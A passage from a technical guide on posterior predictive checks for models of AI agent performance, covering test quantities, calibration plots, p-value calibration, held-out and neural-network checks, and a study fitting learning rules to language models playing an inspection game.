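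Comparing best fits instead, which means refitting the model to every replicated data set, can give a different answer. Gelman and colleagues work through a linear model with 250 observations and 200 parameters, whose smallest possible chi-squared distance from the data is 80. The expected value is 50 in both versions of the check. Comparing best fits gives a standard deviation of 10, so the data are three standard deviations farther from the model than expected. Using the parameter-dependent quantity gives a standard deviation of 30, so the data look unremarkable.

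They interpret the difference as a real misfit that may do little harm to practical conclusions. That may be right for an overall measure such as chi-squared. But item response models tend to have many parameters relative to the amount of data, so an evaluator who relies on a broad parameter-dependent quantity could miss a fault that a narrower one would catch.

### Matching quantities to missing components

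Each quantity below responds to a particular kind of structure. The last column gives the simulation that suits it.

| Test quantity | Missing component it can reveal | What to simulate |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of success counts across tasks | Task difficulty, or another cause that attempts at a task share | New attempts at the same tasks |
| Correlation between pairs of questions, beyond what the model predicts | A second ability | The same systems on the same questions |
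| Number of switches between success and failure, or the longest run | Memory from one attempt to the next | New attempts in the original order |
| Failures on the easiest tasks | A lapse rate | New attempts at the same tasks |
| Difference in success rate between prompt formats, or with and without a tool | An omitted condition | New attempts under the same conditions |
| Number of scores in the middle of the range, which is low if there are two peaks | A mixture of behaviours | New tasks or new systems, if each has its own parameter |

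The check on pairs of questions tests local independence, the assumption that once ability and difficulty are given, answers to different questions are unrelated. Two questions that both need long multiplication may violate it. Systems that are good at arithmetic will tend to get both right, and systems that are bad at it will tend to get both wrong, even if their overall abilities are equal. For questions i and j, each answered once by every system, a suitable quantity is

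D(y, θ) = Σₛ (yₛᵢ − pₛᵢ)(yₛⱼ − pₛⱼ)

Subtracting the predictions removes the correlation that arises only because more capable systems do better on everything. A benchmark of 100 questions has 4,950 pairs, so a few large values are bound to appear by chance. It is usually more informative to average D over all pairs of arithmetic questions and compare this with the average for pairs from different subjects.

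The number of switches between success and failure is useful to compare when the order of attempts carries information. The online chapter *Posterior predictive checking* describes a basketball player who has a long hot streak followed by a long cold one. The success rate looks ordinary, but there is only one switch between makes and misses. Suppose an agent solves its first ten attempts at a task and fails the next ten. Under a model with independent attempts and a uniform prior on the success rate, replicated data sets average about nine switches, and only about one in 2,000 has fewer than two. The agent may have carried something over in its memory, though a website that went offline after the tenth attempt would produce the same record. An unusually high number of switches is also informative, since a rock-paper-scissors player that avoids repeating its last move changes moves more often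 than a model without memory predicts.

A model can match the overall success rate even if it omits a condition that has a large effect. Suppose a system succeeds on 70 of 100 attempts with web access and 30 of 100 without it. A model with a single success rate fits the total of 100 successes. But in data sets replicated from that model, the difference between the success rates with and without web access centres on zero, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, so the observed difference of 40 points is far larger than the model predicts. The evaluator can only run this check if she recorded which attempts had web access.

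A broader measure than the number of peaks can sometimes reveal a mixture. Gelman and colleagues checked a model of 93 infants scored by psychologists for movement and crying at four months and for fear at fourteen months. When the model had only one type of infant, so that the three scores were unrelated, a likelihood-ratio measure of misfit gave p-values of 2.4% for its best-fit version and 5.8% for its parameter-dependent version. With two types (inhibited and uninhibited children), the values were 93% and 74%. Psychological theory had already suggested at least two types. An evaluator who suspects that a system sometimes answers seriously and sometimes refuses would have a similar reason to look for a mixture.

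### Graphs for yes/no data

Plots can show structure that no single number captures, but the most familiar ones fail when each outcome is a success or a failure. A histogram then has only two bars, and the success rate determines the height of both. Even the simplest model can match that rate, so the real and simulated bars will match too. Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow*, call these plots almost always useless for checking models of such data, and consider smoothed density curves even worse.

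They demonstrate the problem with data from an experiment on controlling cockroaches in city apartments, using models that predict whether any cockroaches will turn up. One gives every case the same probability. A second, a negative binomial regression for counts, allows overdispersion and uses information about each case. The bars for both models agree with the data and show no clear difference between the models.

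A calibration plot shows how the two models differ. The analyst sorts the cases into bins by predicted probability, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plots the observed frequency in each bin against the average prediction. Points on the diagonal mean the predictions match the frequencies. The model with one probability puts all cases at the same point on the diagonal, so it is calibrated but cannot tell likely cases from unlikely ones. The regression can, but it is underconfident when it predicts that no cockroaches will appear.

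This plot can change drastically with the choice of bins. Säilynoja and colleagues therefore recommend a version developed by Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, which uses the pool-adjacent-violators (PAV) algorithm. The analyst sorts the cases by predicted probability and records each outcome as 0 or 1. Wherever a value is followed by a smaller one, the algorithm replaces both with their average, and it continues pooling until the sequence never falls. For predictions of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 with outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, the result is 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The analyst plots these values against the predictions, then repeats the calculation on replicated data sets. The replicated curves form a band that shows how far the curve would stray from the diagonal if the model were right.

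The model's probabilities are too low where the curve is above the diagonal and too high where it is below. A lapse rate would appear at the right-hand end: if a system fails 5% of even the easiest tasks, the curve levels off near 0.95 while the predictions continue towards 1. In the cockroach example, a third model with an extra term for finding no cockroaches stayed inside the band and also produced a wider range of predictions than the regression.

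A model can be well calibrated over all cases and still omit a condition that affects the outcome. The single-rate model of web access predicts about 50% for every attempt and half of them succeed, so its one point on the calibration plot lies on the diagonal. To find the fault, the evaluator has to plot the residuals, the differences between outcomes and predictions, against whether the system had web access. Säilynoja and colleagues plotted theirs against the number of cockroaches at the start of the study and found that the simpler regression overestimated the chance of seeing any cockroaches where the starting number was very low. For an evaluator, task length, prompt format and the date of the run are natural variables to plot residuals against.

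When each task has several attempts, she can also plot counts. A rootogram shows how many tasks had zero successes, one success and so on, beside the numbers the model predicts, on a square-root scale that makes small frequencies visible. In an ArviZ example with horseshoe crabs, a Poisson model predicts too few zeros, too many counts from one to four, and too few of most counts from six upwards, which indicates overdispersion. The pattern is more extreme in the 20-task example, and a rootogram would also show that no task has three or five successes, while the single-rate model predicts more than four tasks at each count.

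### Starting from the decision

An evaluator could invent endless test quantities, and every model would fail some of them. Gelman and colleagues recommend choosing quantities that reflect what the analyst wants to infer, along with some standard checks of overall fit. They cite an analysis that estimated a population total from a random sample. Some seemingly reasonable models, including the log-normal, fitted the sample total poorly and also gave poor estimates of the population total. The same models could give excellent estimates of the population median.

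The cost of running an agent presents the same problem, because a few very long runs may account for much of the bill. An evaluator who uses a log-normal model of cost per run to budget for 1,000 runs should compare the real and simulated total costs. Unlike the check on total successes, this one can fail, because the log-normal is fitted to the logarithms of the costs and not to the costs themselves. Someone who only wants to know what a typical run costs can check the median, and may accept a model that the first evaluator has to reject.

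The decision also determines what to simulate. Suppose a company plans to give an agent eight tries at each new job and keep any solution that passes an automatic test. The evaluator should compare the number of tasks solved at least once in eight tries, and should redraw the difficulties because the jobs will be new. If the company instead wants to run the agent unattended on a fixed set of routine jobs, the evaluator should keep the difficulties and compare failures on the easiest tasks and the longest run of failures.

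For faults that don't follow directly from the decision, Schad, Betancourt and Vasishth (2019), in *Toward a principled Bayesian workflow in cognitive science*, suggest imagining the model one would build with unlimited time, data and computing power. The analyst fits a simple model first and chooses quantities that would reveal the structures left out of it. Schad and colleagues add that researchers can register these quantities before collecting data. This would rule out the kind of after-the-fact choice in Kruschke's second example.

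How large a discrepancy has to be before it matters also depends on how the model will be used. Gelman describes a model of elections in which 12.6% of the real contests changed parties, while in 95% of the replicated data sets between 13.0% and 14.3% did. The model clearly failed the check, but he judged a difference of about one percentage point to have no practical significance. An error of that size in an agent's predicted success rate would rarely matter to someone choosing a coding assistant. A similar error could matter a great deal if the model predicted that the agent would harmfully delete files in one run in 1,000 and the real rate was one in 100.

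## How a check differs from a goodness-of-fit test, and how to read its p-value

Posterior predictive checks and goodness-of-fit tests, such as the chi-squared test, both compare data with a model's predictions and produce a p-value. Analysts use a goodness-of-fit test to accept or reject the whole model at a stated long-run error rate. An analyst who tests at the 5% level will wrongly reject about one correct model in 20. A posterior predictive check has no guaranteed error rate, because its purpose is to find where a model goes wrong.

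| | Goodness-of-fit test | Posterior predictive check |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide whether to reject the model | Find features of the data that the model fails to reproduce |
| Test quantity | Usually one overall measure of misfit | Several, each aimed at a suspected missing component |
| Reference distribution | The distribution of the measure under a correct model, which must not depend on the unknown parameters | The distribution of the quantity in replicated data |
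| Verdict | Reject or don't reject | The size and direction of each discrepancy |

A posterior predictive check and a goodness-of-fit test can use the same quantity. For the 20 tasks with eight attempts each, the chi-squared test of a single success rate squares the difference between each task's count and the average of 4, divides by the model's variance of 2, and sums the results. The total is 16 × 4² / 2, or 128. If the model were correct, the total would exceed 30.1 in only 5% of data sets, so the test rejects the model. The variance check used essentially the same quantity, and the model failed it just as clearly. With either method, an evaluator who then looks at the counts will start to suspect that the tasks differ in difficulty.

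### Size of the misfit and amount of data

Suppose a model predicts that a system's success rate is exactly 0.500, and the true rate is 0.503. After 1,000 attempts, the standard error of the observed rate is 0.016, so the model is off by 0.2 standard errors and a test will reject it hardly more often than a correct model. After a million attempts, the standard error is 0.0005, so the model is off by 6 standard errors and the test will reject it practically every time. The model's error is the same in both cases, so rejection depends on how much data the evaluator collected as well as on how wrong the model is. With a small sample, a test can also miss a large error. If the model predicts 0.5 and the true rate is 0.7, a test on ten attempts at the 5% level misses the error about 85% of the time.

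The p-value of a check has the same weakness. Because this model has no unknown parameters, its replicated data come from the same distribution that the test uses, and the p-value is an ordinary classical one. The check adds something only if the evaluator compares the replicated and real values themselves. After a million attempts, about 95% of replicated data sets have between 499,000 and 501,000 successes, while the real one has about 503,000. She can see that the model fails and that its success rate is about 0.3 percentage points too low. She could have learned the same from a confidence interval reported with the test.

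A formal test is the better tool when someone has to make the same yes-or-no decision repeatedly. Suppose an evaluator runs a fixed set of tasks every night to find out whether a developer has replaced the network behind a product name. At the 1% level she can expect three or four false alarms a year, and she can decide whether her team has time to investigate them. An unchanged network in an unchanged set-up has the same success rate every night, so there is little force here in the usual objection that every model is false and enough data will reject it.

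For some other models, it may be impossible to construct a sensible classical test. *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness* gives the tomography model as an example and mentions strong prior distributions as one source of the difficulty. Item response models raise a similar problem because the prior keeps the task difficulties close to one another, so it is unclear how many free parameters to subtract when calculating the degrees of freedom for a chi-squared test.

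### Why the p-value is not uniform

When a model is correct, the p-value of a formal test is uniformly distributed, so it falls below 0.05 in 5% of data sets, below 0.20 in 20%, and so on. Statisticians call such a p-value calibrated. Posterior predictive p-values usually aren't calibrated.

Suppose n observations come from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and known standard deviation σ. The prior for θ is flat, and the test quantity is the average of the observations, ȳ.

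1. The posterior distribution of θ is normal, centred on ȳ, with variance σ²/n.
2. At any given θ, the average of a replicated data set is normal, centred on θ, with variance σ²/n.
3. Averaged over the posterior, the replicated average is therefore normal, centred on ȳ, with variance 2σ²/n.

The replicated averages follow a normal distribution centred on ȳ, so half of them exceed ȳ and the p-value is 0.5 for every possible data set.

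An informative prior often changes this only a little. Let the prior be normal with standard deviation σ₀, and let ρ = nσ₀²/(nσ₀² + σ²), which is the weight that the posterior mean gives to the data rather than to the prior. If the model and the prior are both correct, the p-value is distributed as

1 − Φ( √((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)) · Z ),

where Z is a standard normal variable and Φ is its cumulative distribution function. This is uniform at ρ = 0 and always 0.5 at ρ = 1. With ten observations and σ₀ = σ, ρ is 0.91, and 95% of p-values lie between 0.33 and 0.67. To get a p-value below 0.05, the average would have to be more than seven standard deviations above what the prior led the analyst to expect.

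Hjort and colleagues found the same limit for a parameter-dependent quantity, the squared distance between the average and θ. With plenty of data, the distance from θ to the observed average has the same distribution as the distance from θ to a replicated average, so each is larger half the time. They showed that this happens for a broad class of models and distance measures.

The fit partly determines many test quantities. Suppose a system makes 1,000 attempts at similar tasks, and the evaluator suspects something changed halfway. The system succeeds 270 times in the first 500 attempts and 230 times in the last 500. She fits a single success rate with a uniform prior and uses the number of successes in the first half as her test quantity. The replicated counts centre on 250 with a standard deviation of 13.7, and the p-value is 0.08. If she instead uses the difference between the halves,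 the observed value is 40, the replicated values centre on zero with a standard deviation of 15.8, and the p-value is 0.006.

The first-half count gives the weaker result because those 500 attempts also helped to set the success rate that she compares them with. For a large sample and a model with one parameter, let r be the correlation between the test quantity and the estimate of the parameter. If the model is correct, the p-value is distributed as

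1 − Φ( √((1 − r²)/(1 + r²)) · Z ).

For the first-half count, r² is one half, so a correct model gives a p-value below 0.05 in only about 0.2% of data sets. For the difference, r is zero, and the p-value is uniform apart from small jumps, which arise because counts are whole numbers. Choosing a quantity that the fit does not affect may therefore solve the problem with no extra work.

In 2000, Robins, van der Vaart and Ventura proved more generally that the posterior predictive p-value is conservative in large samples whenever the average value of the test quantity depends on the parameters θ. A conservative p-value clusters more tightly around 0.5 than a uniform one would. Simulating from the single best estimate of θ also gives a conservative p-value, though less so, and in the first-half example it would fall below 0.05 in 1% of data sets. They also found that test quantities that depend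 on θ can give conservative p-values even when their average does not depend on θ.

Posterior predictive p-values can also be too small, but Meng showed in 1994 that when data come from the stated prior and model, the chance of a p-value at or below α is at most 2α.

### The dispute over using the data twice

Critics attribute this conservatism to using the data twice, once to fit the model and again to judge whether the same data look surprising under it. In *P Values for Composite Null Models*, Bayarri and Berger (2000) proposed two replacements for the posterior predictive p-value. According to Hjort and colleagues, Bayarri and Berger had found a case where the p-value was 0.409 even though the data clashed seriously with the model. Hjort and colleagues also cite complaints that these p-values missed faults in logistic regressions with normally distributed effects, which are close relatives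 of item response models.

Statisticians disagree about what counts as double use of the data. The *Rejoinder* (2000) to comments on Bayarri and Berger's article reports that two commentators, Michael Evans and Hal Stern, took opposite views. Evans argued that the only way to avoid double use is to fit the model to one part of the data and assess it on an independent part.

In *Two simple examples for understanding posterior p-values*, Gelman (2013) disputes this criticism because the p-value is a valid posterior probability. In the first-half example, 0.08 is the probability, given the single-rate model and the data, that a replication would have at least 270 successes in its first half. This is a correct statement about predictions, even though 8% is not an error rate. Similarly, a p-value of 0.5 for an average correctly indicates that the fitted model predicts averages like the observed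 one. In *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*, he traces the dispute to whether the goal is to reject models with a specified probability or to explore how they fail to fit the data, and calls the lack of uniformity "a feature not a bug".

*Understanding posterior p-values* (2013) describes two examples with normal data, one where the check's low power is desirable and another where the check seems inappropriate.

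Gelman explains in his reply what the p-value means, but an evaluator still has to decide whether 0.08 is a reason to worry. If she compares it with the customary 0.05, she is treating it as calibrated, and Hjort and colleagues warn that 0.28 may be extremely surprising in one situation and 0.06 unremarkable in another. A value very close to 0 or 1 is still strong evidence of misfit, since a correct model rarely produces one. A value in the middle is weak evidence of fit unless the evaluator has reason to think that fitting the parameters did not determine the quantity being checked.

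### Removing the test quantity from the posterior

Bayarri and Berger's partial posterior predictive p-value removes from the posterior whatever the test quantity contributed to it. If t is the observed value of T, the analyst simulates from

p(θ | y without t) ∝ p(y | θ) p(θ) / p(t | θ).

In the first-half example, the likelihood of all the data is proportional to θ⁵⁰⁰(1 − θ)⁵⁰⁰, and the probability of 270 successes in the first half is proportional to θ²⁷⁰(1 − θ)²³⁰. Dividing the likelihood by this probability leaves θ²³⁰(1 − θ)²⁷⁰, which is the likelihood of the second half alone. The evaluator is therefore predicting the first half from the second. The p-value falls from 0.08 to 0.006, which is also the p-value for the difference between the halves.

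Their other replacement, the conditional predictive p-value, conditions on an estimate of θ made after setting aside the test quantity. Robins and colleagues proved that both replacements are uniformly distributed in large samples. A later *Rejoinder* (2007) concentrates on the partial version because the two are practically indistinguishable.

The difficulty is computing p(t | θ). It has a simple formula when t is a count of successes, but usually not when t is the longest run of failures in an item response model with hundreds of parameters. Without a formula, the analyst has to estimate the probability by simulation at many values of θ. The method also turns into Box's prior predictive check if the test quantity contains all the data's information about θ, because removing that information leaves only the prior. This happens with the total number of successes in the single-rate model.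 If the prior is flat over all real numbers, as in the normal example, the analyst can't simulate from it.

### Recalibrating by simulation

Hjort and colleagues (*Journal of the American Statistical Association*, 2006) keep the posterior predictive p-value but calculate how often a correct model would produce one at least as small.

1. Compute the posterior predictive p-value for the real data.
2. Draw a parameter value from the prior and simulate a complete data set from it.
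3. Fit the model to the simulated data and compute the p-value in the same way.
4. Repeat the second and third steps B times. The calibrated p-value is the share of simulated p-values that are no larger than the real one.

The result is uniform by construction if the model and prior are correct. If each p-value takes A simulations, B repetitions take A × B simulations and B new fits. For a model that takes ten minutes to fit, 1,000 repetitions would occupy one machine for about a week. In *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent*, Liu, Fisher and colleagues (2026) consider this impractical for their problem. They reconstruct underground structure from the travel times of seismic waves, and every fit requires solving a differential equation many times.

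Calibration also makes the result depend on the prior. Suppose ten normal observations with σ = 1 have an average of 15, and the prior for their mean is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 5. The formula that Hjort and colleagues derive for the squared distance then gives an ordinary p-value of 0.495 and a calibrated one of about 0.003. The calibrated value is low because the average is three prior standard deviations from the centre of the prior, not because the data look less normal. Hjort and colleagues consider this appropriate because they think the prior and the data model should be assessed together. As with Box's check, such a failure is informative only if the evaluator intends the prior to be taken seriously, for instance as a developer's claim about a success rate.

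### Checking held-out data

*Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (Dutta and Moran, 2026) describes a holdout predictive check that Moran, Blei and Ranganath published in 2024. The analyst fits the model to one part of the data, simulates replicated data from the resulting posterior, and compares them with the held-out part. Under standard conditions, the p-value is calibrated in large samples.

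For normal data with a flat prior, the held-out check is calibrated at any sample size. With n₁ observations in the fit and n₂ held out, the replicated average has variance σ²(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) around the average of the fitted part. If the model is correct, the held-out average varies around the fitted average by the same amount. The check on the mean, which always gave a p-value of 0.5 when the same data were used for fitting and checking, can now fail if the mean shifted between the two parts.

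Holding out data leaves less for both the fit and the check. In the earlier example, 20 tasks fell into two groups, with success rates of 20% and 80%. Under the uniform prior, only about 1% of replicated sets of 20 new tasks had no task in the middle range. If the evaluator holds out five of the tasks, about a third of replicated sets of five have no task in that range, so the check can no longer reveal the two groups. She should also choose the split before she looks at the results, since the p-value depends on the split.

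The data she holds out has to match what she wants to predict. If she holds out random attempts, other attempts at the same tasks stay in the data used to fit the model, and a scoring script that wrongly rejects every solution to one task will affect both the fitted and the held-out data. Holding out whole tasks avoids this. Records that depend on one another are harder to divide. Liu and colleagues found it difficult to construct a held-out set from seismic measurements because the measurements are linked in space and time. Records from an agent that carries notes from one job to the next would be hard to divide for the same reason.

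Liu and colleagues propose a different approach that needs no held-out data. They let the parameter vary across observations, choose the distribution of values that best predicts the data, and compare it with the ordinary posterior. If the model is right, both should concentrate on the same value as the amount of data grows. In the example of 20 tasks with eight attempts each, if each task's count is one observation, the fitted distribution would spread towards 0 and 1 while the posterior stayed near 0.5. A formal version of this comparison again requires many simulated data sets and refits, so for the seismic problem they compare the two distributions by eye.

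*Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks* (2025) presents a calibrated method that works without splitting the data or refitting the model to simulated data. The analyst writes the model as a procedure that turns independent uniform random numbers into parameters and data, then uses the posterior to draw values of those numbers that could have produced the real data. If the model and its prior are correct, the drawn values are also independent and uniform, whatever the size of the data set. Patterns in them show which part of the procedure is wrong. The guarantee holds only to the extent that the software samples accurately from the posterior, and the analyst must be able to simulate from the prior.

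### Correcting for many checks

An evaluator who runs 20 independent, calibrated checks on a correct model has a 64% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of checks. With a threshold of 0.05/20, or 0.0025, the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%, even if the checks are related.

For ordinary posterior predictive p-values, Meng's bound means she has to halve the threshold again, to 0.00125, to keep the same guarantee. If she also counts values near 1 as failures, she has to halve it once more. She needs tens of thousands of replicated data sets to estimate p-values this small. Most posterior predictive p-values are already conservative, so after the correction her checks may detect only large faults.

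Combining the checks into one is often better. The analyst computes all 20 quantities for each replicated data set, expresses each as a number of standard deviations from its average across the replicated data sets, and records the largest. She then does the same for the real data and compares its largest value with the replicated ones. This accounts for relations between the quantities, because all 20 are computed from the same replicated data sets. For the 4,950 pairs of questions in a 100-question benchmark, the combined check would show whether the most strongly related pair is more extreme than the largest of 4,950 chance values. Any conservatism in the individual checks carries over to the combined check, so its error rate is not exact.

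Each time an analyst improves a model and checks it again, she has another chance of rejecting an adequate model by mistake. *Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks* recommends alpha spending, in which the analyst divides a total error rate among successive models. She might allow 2.5% for the first model, 1.25% for the second, and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. This method requires calibrated p-values.

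A researcher who is only exploring may prefer to report the size of every discrepancy without a threshold. She risks adding a component to explain a pattern that arose by chance. Checking the pattern in new data is the best protection, since a chance pattern is unlikely to recur.

### Fitted models that are neural networks

Evaluators can also use a neural network as the fitted model. For instance, they might train a network on summaries of agent runs, such as their length, cost and number of errors, so that it can generate realistic new summaries. A variational autoencoder (VAE) is one such network. It encodes each summary as a few hidden numbers, called latent variables, and learns to reconstruct the summary from them. The latent variables have a simple prior, usually a standard normal distribution.

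Records generated from this prior often look unrealistic, because the latent variables that the network infers for real data don't follow the prior. Many developers therefore fit the network first and then sample latent variables from the distribution inferred from the data, the aggregated posterior. Dutta and Moran's aggregated posterior predictive check tests this two-stage procedure:

1. Divide the data into a training set, an aggregation set and a held-out set.
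2. Fit the model to the training set.
3. Pick a record at random from the aggregation set, draw latent variables from their posterior given that record, and generate a new record from them.
4. Repeat the third step until the replicated data set is as large as the held-out one.
5. Generate many such data sets and compare their test quantities with the held-out value.

They first tried it on probabilistic principal component analysis, a simple linear model. Each record had ten measurements that depended on two latent variables, and the test quantity was the average of all the measurements. They simulated 500 data sets, each with 5,000 training records, 5,000 aggregation records and 1,000 held-out records. When the normal prior was correct, the p-values were close to uniform for both the aggregated check and a held-out check that drew latent variables from the prior.

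In the other case, the prior was wrong. The latent variables came from two clusters, with 70% of records around (3, 3) and 30% around (−1, −1), but the fitted model assumed a single normal distribution centred on zero. The model failed the check based on the prior almost every time, while the p-values of the aggregated check stayed close to uniform.

This result suits someone who wants realistic synthetic records, because the two-stage procedure reproduced the average despite the wrong prior. Someone looking for missing components could easily misread it. The model lacks the two clusters, and the aggregated check passed because it took them from the data. The failure of the prior-based check doesn't identify the clusters either. The latent variables average 1.8 instead of 0, and a single cluster centred on 1.8 would have shifted the overall average in the same way.

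The results for neural networks were more mixed. Dutta and Moran trained VAEs on synthetic data with many extreme values and ran 200 trials, each with 10,000 training, 10,000 aggregation and 2,000 held-out records. The p-values had peaks at 0 and 1, so there were more failures than a calibrated check of a correct procedure would produce. The procedure may not have reproduced the data, or training and approximation errors may have been too large. On stock-market returns and images of handwritten digits, the p-values of the basic version were consistent with a uniform distribution. Dutta and Moran's proof of calibration requires the held-out set to be small compared with the training and aggregation sets, which is hard to arrange with only a few hundred agent runs.

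The test quantity still matters when the fitted model is a network. Barkhof and Aziz (2022), in *Statistical Model Criticism of Variational Auto-Encoders*, discuss an earlier method that searches for the statistic on which real and generated data differ most. They object that a search this flexible will eventually reject most models, since most are imperfect in some respect. They prefer to derive the statistic from a simpler model of the structure the user cares about. They then measure how far each VAE's output departs from a control group of real data, which lets them compare the networks' weaknesses instead of accepting or rejecting each network.

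### Models that only generate predictions

Some fitted models have no parameters that an analyst can draw from a posterior. For example, an evaluator could put an agent's records from 50 tasks into a language model's prompt and ask it to predict whether the agent will solve the next task. Here the language model is the fitted model and the agent is the system being modelled. The language model can generate further records, but it provides no θ.

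Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei (2024), in *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?*, replace θ with a long run of generated data. A large enough data set simulated at one value of θ contains roughly the same information as θ itself. Their procedure is as follows:

1. Start with the n real examples in the prompt.
2. Let the language model generate another example, add it to the prompt, and repeat until there are N examples. This extended prompt serves as one posterior draw.
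3. Generate n replicated examples independently from the extended prompt.
4. Measure how improbable the language model finds the replicated examples and a held-out set of real ones, given the extended prompt.
5. Repeat from the start M times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the replicated examples are at least as improbable as the real ones.

They prove that this p-value would equal the posterior predictive one if N were infinite, under conditions that include independent observations at a given θ. The proof uses Doob's theorem, a result about martingales (sequences whose expected next value equals the present one). They leave the error from stopping at a finite N to future work.

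Tests with Llama-2 7B, a language model released in 2023, examined whether a low p-value would identify tasks that the model couldn't do. The model could classify the sentiment of film reviews and the topics of news stories, but did little better than guessing when it had to judge whether two medical questions meant the same or whether one sentence followed from another. With 4 to 64 examples in the prompt, the p-value separated the two groups of tasks with better than 50% accuracy at every threshold from 0.01 to 0.5. That is a weak standard, and these runs used only 20 repetitions and ten generated examples. With 20 repetitions, the smallest p-value above zero is 0.05, so a threshold of 0.01 picks out only the cases in which no replicated set was as improbable as the real one.

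A version of the check that needs less computation skips the second step and generates the replicated examples directly from the real prompt. It was less likely to reject a task the model could do, but it missed more of the tasks the model couldn't do. In further tests on numerical data, only the full version indicated whether the prompt contained enough examples for accurate predictions.

The assumption that generated examples can replace a posterior may be a serious weakness. A language model's predictions can change with the order of the examples in its prompt, but the theory holds only if that order makes no difference. *Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian Inference* (Frazier and Wang, 2026) studies the general method of extending a data set with a model's own predictions, and shows that the resulting uncertainty depends entirely on the predictor. If the predictor misses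 relevant features of the data, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time may contain it almost never, or always. An evaluator who uses such a predictor for agent runs could therefore get replicated data that vary too little and cause false alarms, or vary too much and hide a missing component.

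## Checks run on models of language-model behaviour

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran a full posterior predictive check on learning rules fitted to language models. They had 2,099 language-model agents and 251 people play two repeated games against computer opponents to find out whether language models choose their moves by predicting the other player. Each agent was a separate run of DeepSeek, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 or Gemini 2.0 Flash.

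### Learning rules for the inspection game

In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. Working is the better choice if an inspection is more likely than not. The employer was a program that adapted to how often the player worked. The language models' prompts contained the last ten rounds and, in one condition, an instruction to predict the employer's choice before choosing.

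Sohail and colleagues fitted four rules to each group of players. In three of them, the player learns from experience at a rate η:

- **Constant rate.** Each player works with a fixed probability and learns nothing.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The player keeps a value V for each action and updates it after a reward R: V ← V + η(R − V). The rule has no term for the employer.
- **Fictitious play.** The player keeps an estimate q of the probability that the employer will not inspect, and updates it after each round: q ← q + η(a − q), where a is 1 if the employer did not inspect and 0 otherwise.
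- **Influence play.** The player also allows for the employer's reaction: q ← q + η(a − q) + κ(w − ŵ). Here w is 1 if the player worked and 0 otherwise, and ŵ is the probability of working that the player thinks the employer expected.

In the last two rules, the probability of working is 1/(1 + exp(−15β(2 − 4q))), where β controls how consistently the player chooses the better action. Suppose q is 0.5, η is 0.3, β is 0.1, and the player has just worked while the employer did not inspect. Fictitious play raises q to 0.65, which makes the probability of working next time 29%. Influence play with κ = 0.2 raises q further, because the player has worked more than the employer expected and so predicts that the employer will inspect less often. At q = 0.5 the rule sets ŵ to 0.2, so the extra term adds 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which brings q to 0.81 and lowers the probability of working to 13%.

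The researchers ranked the rules by approximate leave-one-out accuracy, which estimates the probability a rule would give each choice if it were fitted without that choice. Influence play ranked first for the human players, for GPT-5, and for GPT-4.1 and Gemini when the prompt asked for a prediction. Fictitious play ranked first for DeepSeek with that prompt. With the ordinary prompt, reinforcement learning ranked first for DeepSeek and GPT-4.1, and no learning rule ranked above the constant rate for Gemini.

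### What the winning rules reproduced

For the check, they drew 2,000 sets of parameters from the posterior distribution of each group's winning rule and used each set to simulate a complete data set with as many players and rounds as the real one. Every simulated player kept the parameters of a real player, so the check repeats the game with the same players and doesn't test predictions for new ones. The test quantities were the group averages of the rate of working, the rate of switching actions between rounds, and the payoff on a scale from 0 to 1.

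Sohail and colleagues used a tolerance of 0.05 instead of a p-value. They counted a quantity as reproduced if more than 97.5% of the simulated averages lay within 0.05 of the observed average, as not reproduced if fewer than 2.5% did, and as undecided otherwise. Each cell below gives the observed value followed by the simulated average.

| Group | Winning rule | Rate of working | Switch rate | Payoff | Reproduced |
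|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Influence play | 0.336 / 0.352 | 0.455 / 0.479 | 0.545 / 0.524 | All three |
| GPT-4.1, asked to predict | Influence play | 0.466 / 0.436 | 0.696 / 0.687 | 0.556 / 0.521 | All three |
| GPT-5 | Influence play | 0.343 / 0.324 | 0.531 / 0.426 | 0.533 / 0.516 | Working, payoff |
| Gemini, asked to predict | Influence play | 0.234 / 0.261 | 0.223 / 0.292 | 0.448 / 0.465 | Working, payoff |
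| DeepSeek, asked to predict | Fictitious play | 0.396 / 0.342 | 0.393 / 0.396 | 0.502 / 0.530 | Switching, payoff |
| GPT-4.1 | Reinforcement learning | 0.048 / 0.591 | 0.044 / 0.091 | 0.371 / 0.518 | None |
| DeepSeek | Reinforcement learning | 0.014 / 0.662 | 0.004 / 0.066 | 0.359 / 0.542 | None |

The two groups in which reinforcement learning won hardly ever worked, but their simulated counterparts worked in about 60% of rounds. This mismatch was not visible in the ranking. The reported scores imply that the winning rule for DeepSeek gave the real choices a geometric mean probability of about 95%. The winning rule for humans gave them only about 54%, little better than the 50% expected from random guessing, yet it reproduced all three quantities.

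The ranking uses left-out accuracy, which the researchers compute by predicting each choice from the real rounds before it. After 50 rounds of shirking, it's easy to predict more shirking. In the simulation, the rule has to generate the earlier rounds too. When a simulated player occasionally chooses to work, it gets a reward that raises the value of working, and the simulated players gradually come to work more often than the real ones. Sohail and colleagues saw this upward drift when they plotted the rate of working over time.

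A constant rate of 1.4% would have done better in the simulation, although it did not rank first for DeepSeek. It would match the rate of working, and its switch rate would be at most 2 × 0.014 × 0.986, or 2.8%, well within 0.05 of the observed 0.4%. But it doesn't describe DeepSeek well either, because players who work at random would mostly do so in isolated rounds. The 50 agents worked in about 105 of their 7,500 rounds and switched only about 30 times, so they worked in runs of roughly seven rounds.

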